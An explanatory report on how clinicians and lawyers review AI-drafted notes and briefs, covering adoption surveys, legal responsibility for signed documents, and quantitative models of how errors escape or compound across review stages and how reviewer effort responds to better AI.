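# Human review of AI-generated documents in medicine and law

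## From AI draft to signed note or filed brief

In human review of AI-generated documents, a professional reads and corrects a draft written by an AI system, and a named clinician or lawyer takes responsibility for the result at sign-off. In medicine, the drafts are mostly clinical notes, along with replies to patients and summaries of their records. In law, they include contracts, letters and court documents. A document usually has more than one reader, some before the signature and some after it, and these stages form a review chain.

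The practice rests on the expectation that drafts will contain errors and that people will catch them. Some errors are false statements. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of 57 studies of AI documentation, describe an orthodontic dictation in which an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day came out as at least ten minutes. Other errors are omissions, such as a note without the penicillin allergy that the patient reported, or a brief without a contrary appeal decision. O'Kane and colleagues observe that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

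### How many professionals use AI drafts

The main source of AI drafts in medicine is the AI scribe, software that records a consultation and writes it up. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran in January and February, 28% of US physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Over the same two years, the share using AI to summarise charts rose from 12% to 28%, and the share using it to draft replies to patients' messages rose from 9% to 19%. Doximity, an online network for physicians, put the use of scribes and similar voice tools at 29% in January 2026, close to the survey's figure for documentation.

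The much higher percentages in circulation mostly measure something else. The Association's widely quoted 81% combines the 72% who use at least one AI tool with the 9% who are unsure which tools their practice offers. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of physicians now use AI daily, but that includes searching the medical literature. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on the Epic record system had adopted a scribe by June 2025, but that count includes every hospital whose parent system had installed one or was still installing it. Clinicians who have access to a scribe also may not use it routinely. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, only 32% of the clinicians with a scribe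 used it for more than half of their visits.

Two British surveys taken a few weeks apart gave very different estimates of how many general practitioners use AI scribes. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 were using one in September and October 2025. *Ambient AI in primary care* found 14% of 1,003 in August. Both surveys recruited online, and neither sampled at random. The first sample had too many men, but reweighting it by sex and job role raised the estimate to 43%, so those imbalances don't explain the gap. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the two surveys' estimates.

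The percentages are higher for lawyers, but there is less detail on drafting. 8am (2026), which sells software to law firms, found that 69% of about 1,300 legal professionals used general-purpose AI for work, up from 31% a year before, and that 42% used tools built for lawyers. Most firms had no formal AI policy or training programme, according to LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases the figure in its title on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law-firm attorneys used AI at least weekly, and creating documents was among the four most common uses. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reports that many firms already have people using AI for first drafts. None of these surveys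 counts filings, so they don't show what share of briefs began as AI drafts.

### One clinical note

A microphone records the consultation, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft note, sometimes also using the patient's existing record. The draft then stays in the record system "for the clinician to review, edit, and sign" (*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account from the Cleveland Clinic). The same recording can also be used to produce a letter to the patient and a referral, so one mistake in the transcript can reach several documents before anyone has read any of them.

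Suppose a patient comes in with a cough and the doctor never listens to the chest, but the draft still contains "lungs clear".

The doctor is the first reviewer and the best placed, because she was in the room. She can compare the draft with her memory and, if they still exist, with the recording and the transcript. They may not exist for long, since products differ in what they keep and O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferred where appropriate. Deletion protects privacy but removes the only independent record of what people said. In this example, even the recording would not settle much, because a doctor can use a stethoscope in silence. Only she knows that she didn't use one, and she has to remember that when she signs.

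After the doctor signs the note, a coder translates it into billing codes, normally working from the record alone and checking whether the text supports each code. The false line "Lungs clear" supports an examination, so it makes the claim look better. An insurer may also read the documentation. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compare claim denials, among other outcomes, between doctors with and without scribes. But an insurer that denies a claim for thin documentation has judged the text against payment rules and cannot check it against the visit itself.

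The next clinician can ask the patient again about allergies and medicines and listen to the chest today. He cannot hear how it sounded in March, so if he wants to know whether a crackle is new, he will be comparing it with the false line in the note.

Months later a hospital doctor asks an AI system to summarise the chart. A summary that repeats "lungs clear" matches the notes, so a careful reviewer who checks it against the chart will pass it. The first doctor's one reading of the original note is therefore nearly the only chance to catch this kind of error.

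### One legal brief

A brief is the written argument a lawyer files to persuade a court. Its closest equivalent in England is the skeleton argument. Suppose an associate, a junior lawyer at a firm, uses an AI tool to draft a brief, and the draft cites a case that does not exist. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for that case, even five years later, and find that it isn't there.

The associate can check the law against databases such as Westlaw and Lexis, and the facts against the client's file. A colleague or a piece of software then checks the citations. The three things to check, from easiest to hardest, are whether the case exists, whether the quoted words appear in it, and whether it supports the point. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes fake cases and fake quotations, which are obvious once somebody looks, from misstatements of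 what a real case decided, which are trickier. Somebody has to read the case to catch those misstatements.

The legal databases themselves need checking. In June 2023, a New York judge attached a fabricated opinion to a sanctions order as a warning. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded the opinion's full text, with links on its citations to other fake cases. Both removed the text within days and now put notices on decisions that discuss invented authorities.

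The partner who signs can repeat any of these checks, but has less reason to do so without knowing that AI wrote the draft. Goodman reports in a June 2026 feature on legal AI that, in one English insolvency case, the lawyers in charge did not know their junior associate had used AI.

Opposing counsel, who has no equivalent in a hospital, reads the brief next, with the same databases and a client who gains from every mistake found. Alex Smith of the software company iManage, whom Goodman interviewed, therefore expects invented cases in court to be found, while mistakes in contracts may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The judge and the judge's clerks read the brief last, with the databases and both sides' arguments. Courts may also use AI at this stage. A position statement for judges in England and Wales, which Scottish Legal News covered in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards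 for use of AI*, lets it support court work but not replace judicial decisions. Checking citations takes courts effort, and in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.

A brief is therefore easier to check than a note, but mainly for its citations. David Howorth of the contract-software company Avvoka, whom Goodman quotes, points out that a cited rule either exists or doesn't, whereas a real and plausible clause that is wrong for the matter looks just like good work. If the brief omits an authority, there is nothing on the page to look up, so someone has to redo the research to find it, most likely the opponent whom the missing case would help.

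### Who answers for the result

In US federal courts the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer must sign each filing, and whoever presents it to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims are, or are likely to be, supported by evidence. The rule has no exception for AI-generated text. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, applies the existing duties of competence, candour and supervision. Under that guidance, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Some judges ask for more. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) quotes a Pennsylvania magistrate judge's order that lawyers disclose which parts of a filing AI generated and certify that "each and every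 citation" has been verified under Rule 11.

The Civil Justice Council advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, where lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court. A lawyer who relies on a fictitious case breaches that duty, and the court can respond with measures ranging from public admonition and costs orders to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. In its final report of October 2026, the Council rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare their use of AI and kept them responsible for accuracy under their existing obligations (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use in court documents*). But it wants witnesses of fact to declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, so that the evidence is, as its working group put it, "given in their own words" (Legal Futures, *Witnesses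 of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026).

Medicine has no close counterpart to Rule 11. An American clinician answers for a signed note through malpractice law, licensing boards and the documentation rules of payers such as Medicare. In June 2025, England's health service asked general practitioners not to use AI scribes that fell short of its standards. Derksen and colleagues report that it also reiterated that the individual user or the practice is liable.

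### Terms for judging a review

All of this settles who is to blame for an error, but not how often the signer finds one. Describing that requires separate terms.

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of the errors present at a review stage that the reviewer finds and corrects. If a draft contains ten errors and the doctor fixes seven, her detection rate is 70%. If a second reader then fixes one of the remaining three, his rate is 33%. Errors still in the document after the last review stage, two in this example, are escaped errors. For a brief, the last stage is fairly clear: the court's decision. A medical note may have readers for decades, but the signature is usually the last time anybody has the job of checking the whole text, so in medicine an escaped error will generally mean an error in a signed note.

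Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. A doctor may be showing automation bias if he hears a patient say she has stopped taking a drug and then signs a draft that lists it as current. A medical coder who accepts the same line is not showing this bias, because the coder had no other evidence.

Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Write *H* for the person's score working alone, *A* for the AI's and *T* for the score of the two together, all on the same task and the same measure. The strict test is

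*T* > max(*H*, *A*).

Suppose a lawyer alone gets 80 citations in 100 right, an AI tool alone gets 90, and the lawyer reviewing the tool's work gets 88. The tool helped the lawyer, but the pair fails the test because the lawyer's changes made the tool's work slightly worse on balance. With 93, the pair would pass. A study needs all three scores to apply the test. A study that compares only reviewed and unreviewed drafts can show that review helped, but not whether the doctor would have written a better note unaided. If an AI scribe fails the test, a hospital might still reasonably keep it because it saves time.

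Substitution means that AI replaces human checking, either because reviewers put in less effort or because an organisation removes a human stage. For example, a partner may stop opening the cited cases once the citation software reports no problems, or a firm may drop the associate's check. If the software is more accurate than the associate was, the firm may file briefs with fewer errors. But it loses a second check, whose value depends on whether the software and the associate tend to miss the same errors.

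## Models of how errors add up or cancel across stages

How many errors get through a review chain depends on how good each reader is and on how their mistakes combine. Even if every reader stays equally careful, the chain can work much worse than their individual detection rates suggest. Economists and reliability engineers have built simple models of this, originally for factories, software and whole economies. The versions below hold detection rates fixed, so a doctor who finds 70% of the errors in a bad draft also finds 70% of those in a good one. Real reviewers may become less careful as the AI improves, which requires a different kind of model.

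### Stages that write the document

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled products that take many tasks to make and that a mistake in any one task can ruin. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned. Each task has a quality *q*, the share of its full value that the product keeps, on average, after somebody has done that task. Leaving out capital and the scale of production, the quality of the whole is

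*Q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

Ten stages at 95% therefore give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

A *q* of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or one who always reduces the product's value by 5%. The formula gives the same result for both, but in a clinic a wrong dose in one note out of twenty does more harm than a clumsy sentence in every note.

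The software half of an AI scribe resembles Kremer's production line. If the speech recogniser drops a word, the language model that condenses the transcript usually can't recover it. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, applied the same arithmetic to their own AI system for reviewing medical studies, which runs in ten stages from defining the question to a final quality check. They got the same 60% but argued that it substantially overstates the problem, because people correct errors at several points and the statistical stages run ordinary code that adds no language-model mistakes. They also argue that many errors don't compound, since a study that the system wrongly screens out is "simply absent" from what follows. That is true, but readers of the finished review can't see such an omission on the page. Lin and Yeh report no validation data, so the real figure for their system is unknown.

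A stricter version sets the quality of the whole equal to its worst stage:

*Q* = min(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₙ).

When the quality of the whole is the minimum across stages, ten stages at 95% give 95%. If one of the ten falls to 50%, the product of the stages' qualities drops to 32% and the minimum to 50%. Making the other nine stages perfect would raise the product to 50% and leave the minimum unchanged. Both are weakest-link models, in which the worst stage either sets the quality of the whole or pulls it down steeply. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a model between these two for the whole US economy. In their model, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. If the other tasks had finite output, the total would be lower.

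The strict-minimum version probably fits a transcript, because the note can hold no more of the conversation than the microphone picked up. The product version is a closer fit for a brief, since an invented case and a misquoted statute can each damage it separately.

Two of Kremer's assumptions fail when workers check each other's work. He assumes that different workers make mistakes independently and that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. But a second mediocre proofreader can catch errors the first missed. Kremer recognises this case and treats it as a different kind of production, giving the example of a pilot who can take over if the other fails.

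The best way to pair reviewers can differ from the best way to pair writers. Suppose a firm has four reviewers, two who find 90% of errors and two who find 50%. If it pairs the strong reviewers together and the weak ones together, 1% of errors escape the first pair and 25% escape the second, an average of 13%. If it pairs each strong reviewer with a weak one, 5% escape each pair. Now suppose the same four people write documents in pairs, each writing one half, and that 90% and 50% are their chances of getting a half right. Pairing strong with strong and weak with weak then gives 53% fully correct documents on average, against 45% for mixed pairs. So a firm that puts its best reviewers together on the most important work, as it does with its writers, may leave its other documents badly checked.

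Kremer also considers production in sequence, where workers can spot a defective item and stop wasting effort on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and if the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. The best workers end up last because a late mistake destroys more finished work. Law firms use a similar order, with the partner signing at the end. With a clinical note, the doctor who was in the room reads it first, and everyone who reads it after her knows less about the visit.

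### Stages that check it

For checking, the quantities to multiply are the shares of errors that reviewers miss. If a draft contains *e* errors and the reviewer at stage *i* has detection rate *dᵢ*, then

escaped errors = *e* × (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₙ).

If reviewers catch errors independently, each extra stage helps or, at worst, does nothing. Three reviewers who each find 70% of errors let through 2.7%, compared with 30% for one reviewer alone. This arithmetic underlies the intuition that adding a reviewer will fix things, but it is wrong when "errors" covers several kinds of mistake that the same reviewer finds at very different rates.

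In an invented example, 100 AI-drafted notes together contain 20 false statements and 20 omissions. The doctor finds 70% of the false statements but only 20% of the omissions. A second reader, who was not at the visit and has only the note, finds half of the remaining false statements and none of the remaining omissions.

| | False statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 20 | 20 |
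| The doctor finds | 14 | 4 |
| The second reader finds | 3 | 0 |
| Escaped | 3 | 16 |

Nineteen errors escape, and 16 of them are omissions. Training the second reader to catch every false statement would reduce the total to 16. Adding a third and a fourth reader like him would bring it close to 16 but never below. If the doctor found 40% of the omissions instead of 20%, the total would fall to 15, so a modest improvement in catching omissions would help more than perfect detection of false statements, which the reviewers already catch fairly well.

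The weakest link in this chain is a class of error that the second reader cannot see at all and the doctor mostly misses. A hospital that ranked the two readers to find the weakest link would pick the second reader and spend its money on him instead. Some false statements are as hard for later readers to detect as these errors, such as the "lungs clear" line or a plausible contract clause that is wrong for the deal.

 

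The formula also counts all errors equally. A missing penicillin allergy and a misspelt street name each add one to *e*, so a chain can improve its score by reducing only trivial errors.

### Errors that both reviewers miss

Multiplying the miss rates is only right if the reviewers miss errors independently. Two reviewers who each find 70% of errors will together miss 9% if their misses are independent. If they miss exactly the same errors, they will together miss 30%, the same as one reviewer alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which is about AI systems that review AI-written code, makes this point about two models from the same family. It also argues that reviewers are likely to miss the same errors when they have no outside source, because they can only check the text against itself. A human medical coder who reads only the AI-generated note has the same limitation.

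Using different people, or different software, does not by itself make the misses independent. Reliability engineers worked this out for computer programs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended the idea to several ways of finding faults in one program. Some faults are harder to find than others, and if the same faults are hard for both methods, the methods will tend to fail together even when nobody using one has ever spoken to anybody using the other. Write *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the two reviewers' average miss rates. Then

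share missed by both = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the errors that are hard for one reviewer are also hard for the other, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak.

Of the 40 errors in the 100 notes, the doctor misses 55%, and the second reader would miss 75% if he had the untouched drafts. Multiplying these rates, which assumes the two miss errors independently, predicts that 16.5 errors will escape both. In fact 19 do, because both readers find omissions hard to catch. A specialist who ignored false statements but found half of the omissions, perhaps by listening to the recording, would also miss 75% overall. With the specialist as second reader, however, only 6 false statements and 8 omissions would escape, 14 in all, which is fewer than independence predicts. An organisation choosing a second reviewer should therefore care more about whether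 that person catches the errors the first reviewer misses than about the person's overall score.

The same reasoning applies to one person working with one machine. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models people reading X-ray films for cancer with a computer's help, focusing on how strongly the readers' failures correlate with the computer's.

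The best measurements of how much reviewers' misses overlap come from AI reviewers and planted errors, which researchers insert into a text to count who finds them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compares AI systems that looked for planted errors in astrophysics papers. Systems with similar detection rates found visibly different errors. The most similar pair scored 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. If two reviewers have the same miss rate *m*, the share of errors that both miss is *m*² + kappa × *m*(1 − *m*). Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors and agree as much as that pair would therefore both miss 19%, about halfway between the 9% expected if their misses were independent and the 30% expected if they missed the same errors. Within a single paper, finding one planted error did little to predict whether a system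 would find another. If human readers are similar, a lawyer who catches one bad citation in a brief has learned little about whether she has caught the rest.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of reviews more directly, on 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The records also have problems. Song discarded one run of same-model reviews after discovering that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, and the remaining same-model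 records contain no raw output. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more strongly correlated. A hospital that has one leading model check another's notes should therefore not assume that the two models miss errors independently.

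Organisations often can't tell how many errors their reviewers all missed, because those errors leave no trace. They can try to estimate the number from the overlap between what the reviewers found. If a second reader, working from the same untouched drafts, finds half of the errors that the doctor found, then perhaps he finds half of all errors. This method gives the correct number of false statements in the 100 notes. The second reader finds 10, including 7 of the doctor's 14, and 10 divided by one half is 20. But the method underestimates the total number of errors. The second reader's 10 include 7 of the 18 errors of all kinds that the doctor found, which implies a total of about 26. There are actually 40, and the estimate is too low because it leaves out omissions that neither reader can see.

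*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) analyzes this problem formally, using an invented conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of the 200. If the AI reviewers tend to miss the same papers, the overlaps in their nominations imply that they missed at least 150 other acceptable ones. In that case they found at most 44% of the acceptable papers, and the data are compatible with as little as 13%. Only an audit of the papers that no reviewer nominated can show how many they missed. For clinical notes, the equivalent is to compare a sample of notes that reviewers have already approved with the recordings, which is impossible if the software has deleted them.

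### Corrections that introduce errors

So far a reviewer could fail only by missing something. Reviewers also change things that were right. A doctor may replace the correct dose with the one she remembers, and a lawyer may "fix" an accurate quotation. Let *e* now be the share of statements in the draft that are wrong, *d* the share of these that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct statements that the reviewer makes wrong. After review,

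share wrong = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose 2% of the statements in a draft are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of them but introduces errors into 2% of the correct statements. Then 0.8% of the statements are still wrong from the draft and 1.96% are newly wrong, for a total of 2.76%. The review makes the document worse, even though the reviewer corrects most of the original errors and rarely introduces new ones, because the draft has 49 correct statements for every wrong one.

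Review helps only if *f* is below *ed*/(1 − *e*). When 2% of statements are wrong, that limit is about 1.2%. When 20% are wrong, it is 15%, and the same reviewer would reduce the share of wrong statements from 20% to 9.6%. A reviewer who removes errors overall when the AI is poor can therefore add errors overall once the AI is good, even if the reviewer's own accuracy stays the same.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not solve this. With each reviewer, the share of wrong statements moves closer to *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is 3.2% here, whatever the starting share. A draft that starts with 2% wrong statements gets worse, reaching 2.76% after one reviewer and 3.05% after two. A draft that starts at 20% improves to 9.6% and then 5.6%.

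The lawyer in the earlier example, who turned an AI tool's 90 correct citations out of 100 into 88, could have failed the test for complementarity this way, by fixing four of the ten bad citations and spoiling six of the ninety good ones. The problem is well documented among AI reviewers. Song cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that language models become less accurate when they correct their own answers without outside feedback. Problems can also arise in the reverse arrangement, where a machine prompts a person. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. They warn that such aids may make some decisions worse and that common methods of assessment may miss this. An average can hide the harm because the decisions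 that the computer improved offset the ones it made worse.

In the formula, *f* is a fixed trait of the reviewer, but it surely depends on what she has to check against. A lawyer who opens the case before changing the citation will seldom spoil a correct one, but a doctor who edits from memory at the end of a long day, after the software has deleted the recording, can't check her changes against it. The formula also fits statements better than omissions, since a reviewer who wrongly deletes a correct sentence turns a true statement into an omission.

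### Handing stages over to AI

A hospital that buys an AI scribe also changes how its doctors spend their time. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds this effect to Kremer's model. The qualities of the tasks still multiply, but a worker now has a fixed amount of time to divide among them. When a machine takes over one task at a given quality, the worker spreads the freed time over the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

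A toy example shows how strong this effect can be. A doctor has one hour to examine a patient and write the note. The quality of each task equals the fraction of the hour she gives it, and overall quality is the product of the two. If she splits the hour evenly, overall quality is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An AI scribe writes worse notes, of quality 0.4, but lets her spend the whole hour on the patient, which raises overall quality to 1 × 0.4, or 0.4. A hospital that compared only the scribe's notes with the doctor's would have rejected the scribe.

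Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so assessing each task separately gives the wrong answer. They also conclude that firms may have to adopt several tools at once, even if the tools improve smoothly, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining tasks are bottlenecks and good work on them is now worth more. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take greater care over strategy.

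The value of human review depends largely on how the saved time is used. Gans and Goldfarb assume that the worker uses it for the remaining tasks. If the clinic instead books a second patient into the same hour, the doctor has half an hour for each, and the result for each patient is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, which is worse than having no scribe. They also assume that the machine's quality is fixed and that nobody checks its output. In a clinic, reading the draft is one of the remaining tasks and takes some of the doctor's time. If a quarter of an hour of checking raised the note's quality from 0.4 to 0.7, the doctor would get a better result by checking, since 0.75 × 0.7 is about 0.53. Under this model, careful review is therefore worthwhile, provided that time is reserved for it.

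Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, ask where a firm will put its human checks in the first place. In their model a person can do a step by hand, or an AI can do it and a person verifies the output. The firm can also let the AI run several consecutive steps and have a person verify only the last one. They call such a run a chain. It saves human time because there is one check instead of many. The drawback is that the AI has to get every step right, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for the steps, as in Kremer's model. If an attempt fails, the AI tries again. With a checking time of *t* for each attempt, the expected human time is

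*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

In one example, an AI succeeds 95% of the time on the first step, 30% on the second and 90% on the third. If the firm chooses who does each step separately, the cheapest arrangement is for a person to do the first two and the AI to do the third, at a total cost of 35.4. Having the AI run all three as a chain costs 15.6. The firm gives the AI the second step even though it fails 70% of the time, because stopping for a person to do it would cost more than the retries.

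They find some evidence that work is already moving this way. In data on occupations and business processes, the steps that AI performs are adjacent far more often than chance would produce. AI is also more likely to perform a given step in workflows where it performs the neighbouring steps. An AI scribe that transcribes the visit, writes the note and proposes billing codes fits this pattern, as does a legal tool that researches a question and drafts the argument from the results. In this report's terms, this is substitution by removing a human stage, because nobody reads the transcript or the list of search results any more.

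The chain is safe in the model because the final reviewer catches every bad output, which only leads to another attempt. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts every good output but also 30% of the bad ones, like the 70% reviewers above. The three-step chain produces a good output in about 26% of attempts, so 47% of the outputs the reviewer accepts are bad, compared with 3% for a single step that succeeds 90% of the time. Long chains of unreliable steps are therefore cheap for a firm only if its final reviewer almost never errs.

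*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reaches a compatible result for systems in which software scores the AI's answers and a person takes over after a set number of failures. Allowing more attempts or lowering the passing score can increase the share of work the AI completes alone, but neither change guarantees better output.

Demirer and colleagues also assume that verifying a chain takes no longer than verifying its last step. They acknowledge that verification might take longer as the chain grows, but argue that chaining still saves effort as long as the extra checking for each added step takes less effort than doing the step. This condition holds when an associate checks for invented cases, since looking up a citation is much quicker than finding a good one. But checking for missing cases requires the associate to redo the research, so the firm saves nothing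 by automating it unless the associate skips that check.

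## Models and general experiments on how reviewers respond to AI

Suppose a hospital replaces its AI scribe with a better one, and the number of errors in a batch of drafts falls from 20 to 10. Doctors found 70% of the old scribe's errors, so 6 remained in the signed notes. If they trust the new one more and find only 30%, 7 remain, and the signed notes are slightly worse despite the better drafts.

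Formulas with fixed detection rates can't produce this result. Let *e* and *d* be the number of errors and the detection rate with the old AI, and *e*′ and *d*′ the same quantities with the new one. The better draft leaves more escaped errors when

*e*′(1 − *d*′) > *e*(1 − *d*).

In the example, the doctors break even at a detection rate of 40%. In general, an upgrade that halves the errors makes the final documents worse only if the share of errors that reviewers miss more than doubles. A mediocre reviewer's detection rate can fall further than an excellent reviewer's before this happens. A doctor who finds 95% of 20 errors misses one, so if the upgrade cuts the errors to 10, she must still find 90% to do as well as before.

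If an AI improves enough, fewer errors remain in the final notes, however careless the reviewers become. For example, if reviewers used to miss 6 of 20 errors and the AI now makes only 5, the notes get better even if nobody reads them. The danger arises when the AI is good enough that reviewers relax but still makes too many errors to go without review.

The condition also assumes that the number of documents stays the same. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by 50%. A clinic that books more patients because notes take less time could have the same problem.

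### Why reviewers might look less

Checking takes effort, and it pays off only when there is something wrong to find. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, built a model of this problem. An employer wants to pick the best of several projects. An AI identifies it with probability *r*, at no cost. An employee can also study the projects, and the more effort she makes, the more likely she is to find the one she prefers, which is worth *b* to her. If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI has failed, so the value to her of extra effort is

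(1 − *r*) × *b*.

When an AI succeeds 95% of the time, a reviewer's effort is worth a twentieth of what it would be worth without the AI. She therefore makes less effort or, as Athey and colleagues put it, may "fall asleep at the wheel".

In medicine and law, the person who signs off has the final say. In the model, this restores the employee's motive to make an effort only if she and her employer want different things. When she has the final say, extra effort is worth (1 − β*r*) × *b*, where β is the share of *b* that she gets from the AI's choice. An employee who dislikes the AI's choices has a low β and a good reason to look for herself. But a doctor wants an accurate note about as much as the hospital does, so her β is close to 1, the two expressions are nearly equal, and the right to overrule the AI adds little to her motive. Liability can still motivate her, since it raises *b*.

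In a simple version of the model, *b* is 1, both sides want the same project, and the cost of effort is half its square. The employee then finds the project with probability 1 − *r*, and the chance that either she or the AI finds it is *r* + (1 − *r*)². That chance is 84% with an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, 75% with one that succeeds half the time, and 91% with one that succeeds 90% of the time. With no AI, the formula gives 100%, but only because an unaided employee never fails under these assumptions. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may prefer an AI less reliable than the best one available, unless effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality or the employee's interests are far from the employer's.

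Paying reviewers to be careful becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose reviewers earn a bonus for each correct document. Being careful raises a reviewer's chance of the bonus only when the AI has made a mistake, so if mistakes become ten times rarer, the bonus has to be ten times larger to motivate the same care. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this, building on a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon. If *p* is the AI's error rate, any bonus that rises linearly with accuracy must cost at least some constant divided by *p*. More elaborate schemes may cost less, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the cost still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Doctors and lawyers seldom earn such bonuses. The nearest equivalent is a penalty for missing an error, which also has to grow as errors become rarer.

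Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying reviewers for catching them. Reviewers' incentive to check then depends on how often the employer plants errors and how much it pays, no matter how good the AI becomes. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from the AI's own.

Reviewers may also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if their motivation doesn't change. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. It also points out that even motivated supervisors have limited capacity, so higher pay alone would not be enough.

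These models treat reduced effort as a choice. This partly matches what the AI users quoted in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describe. They say they adjust their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some lapses went unnoticed at the time. One participant realised how little they had been checking only when the AI cited a nonexistent article, which "snapped me out of it". Better incentives may not help such a reviewer much, because they did not consciously decide to check less.

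Reviewers also respond to how good they think the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge the AI's ability and finds that this misjudgement helps determine whether a better AI improves joint work.

### Checked and blind delegation

So far the reviewer has had to use the AI. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the worker choose whether to use it as well as how carefully to check it. A worker who delegates a task and spots an error redoes the task by hand. Write *p*ₐ for the AI's chance of success, *p*ᵥᵥ for the worker's, and *φ* for the share of the AI's errors that the worker detects. The chance of a good result after delegating is

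*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ* × *p*ᵥᵥ.

Checking takes time, and each extra minute finds fewer errors than the last. The worker weighs success against time and either does the task by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking. In the basic model, the worker delegates all similar tasks or none, because if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating the others is too. A tiny difference in skill can therefore change which of the three options a worker chooses.

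In the main illustration, a worker doing the task by hand succeeds 75% of the time, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Two workers could be equally quick at the task itself but differ slightly in how well they check the AI's work. The weaker checker would catch slightly under 22% of the AI's errors, so she does the task by hand. The better checker catches about 22%, so he delegates and succeeds 71% of the time. He succeeds less often than she does because he values the time he saves more than the accuracy he loses. His employer loses more from a failure than he does and would prefer that he do the task by hand.

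A better AI can have the same effect. Suppose its success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A third worker, who is just as quick but can spot almost none of the AI's mistakes, now delegates the task without checking instead of doing it by hand, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Strong checkers benefit from the AI. An equally quick worker who catches 72% of the original AI's errors reaches a success rate of 84%. The workers in this model are not lazy or biased, and they all know exactly how good the AI is.

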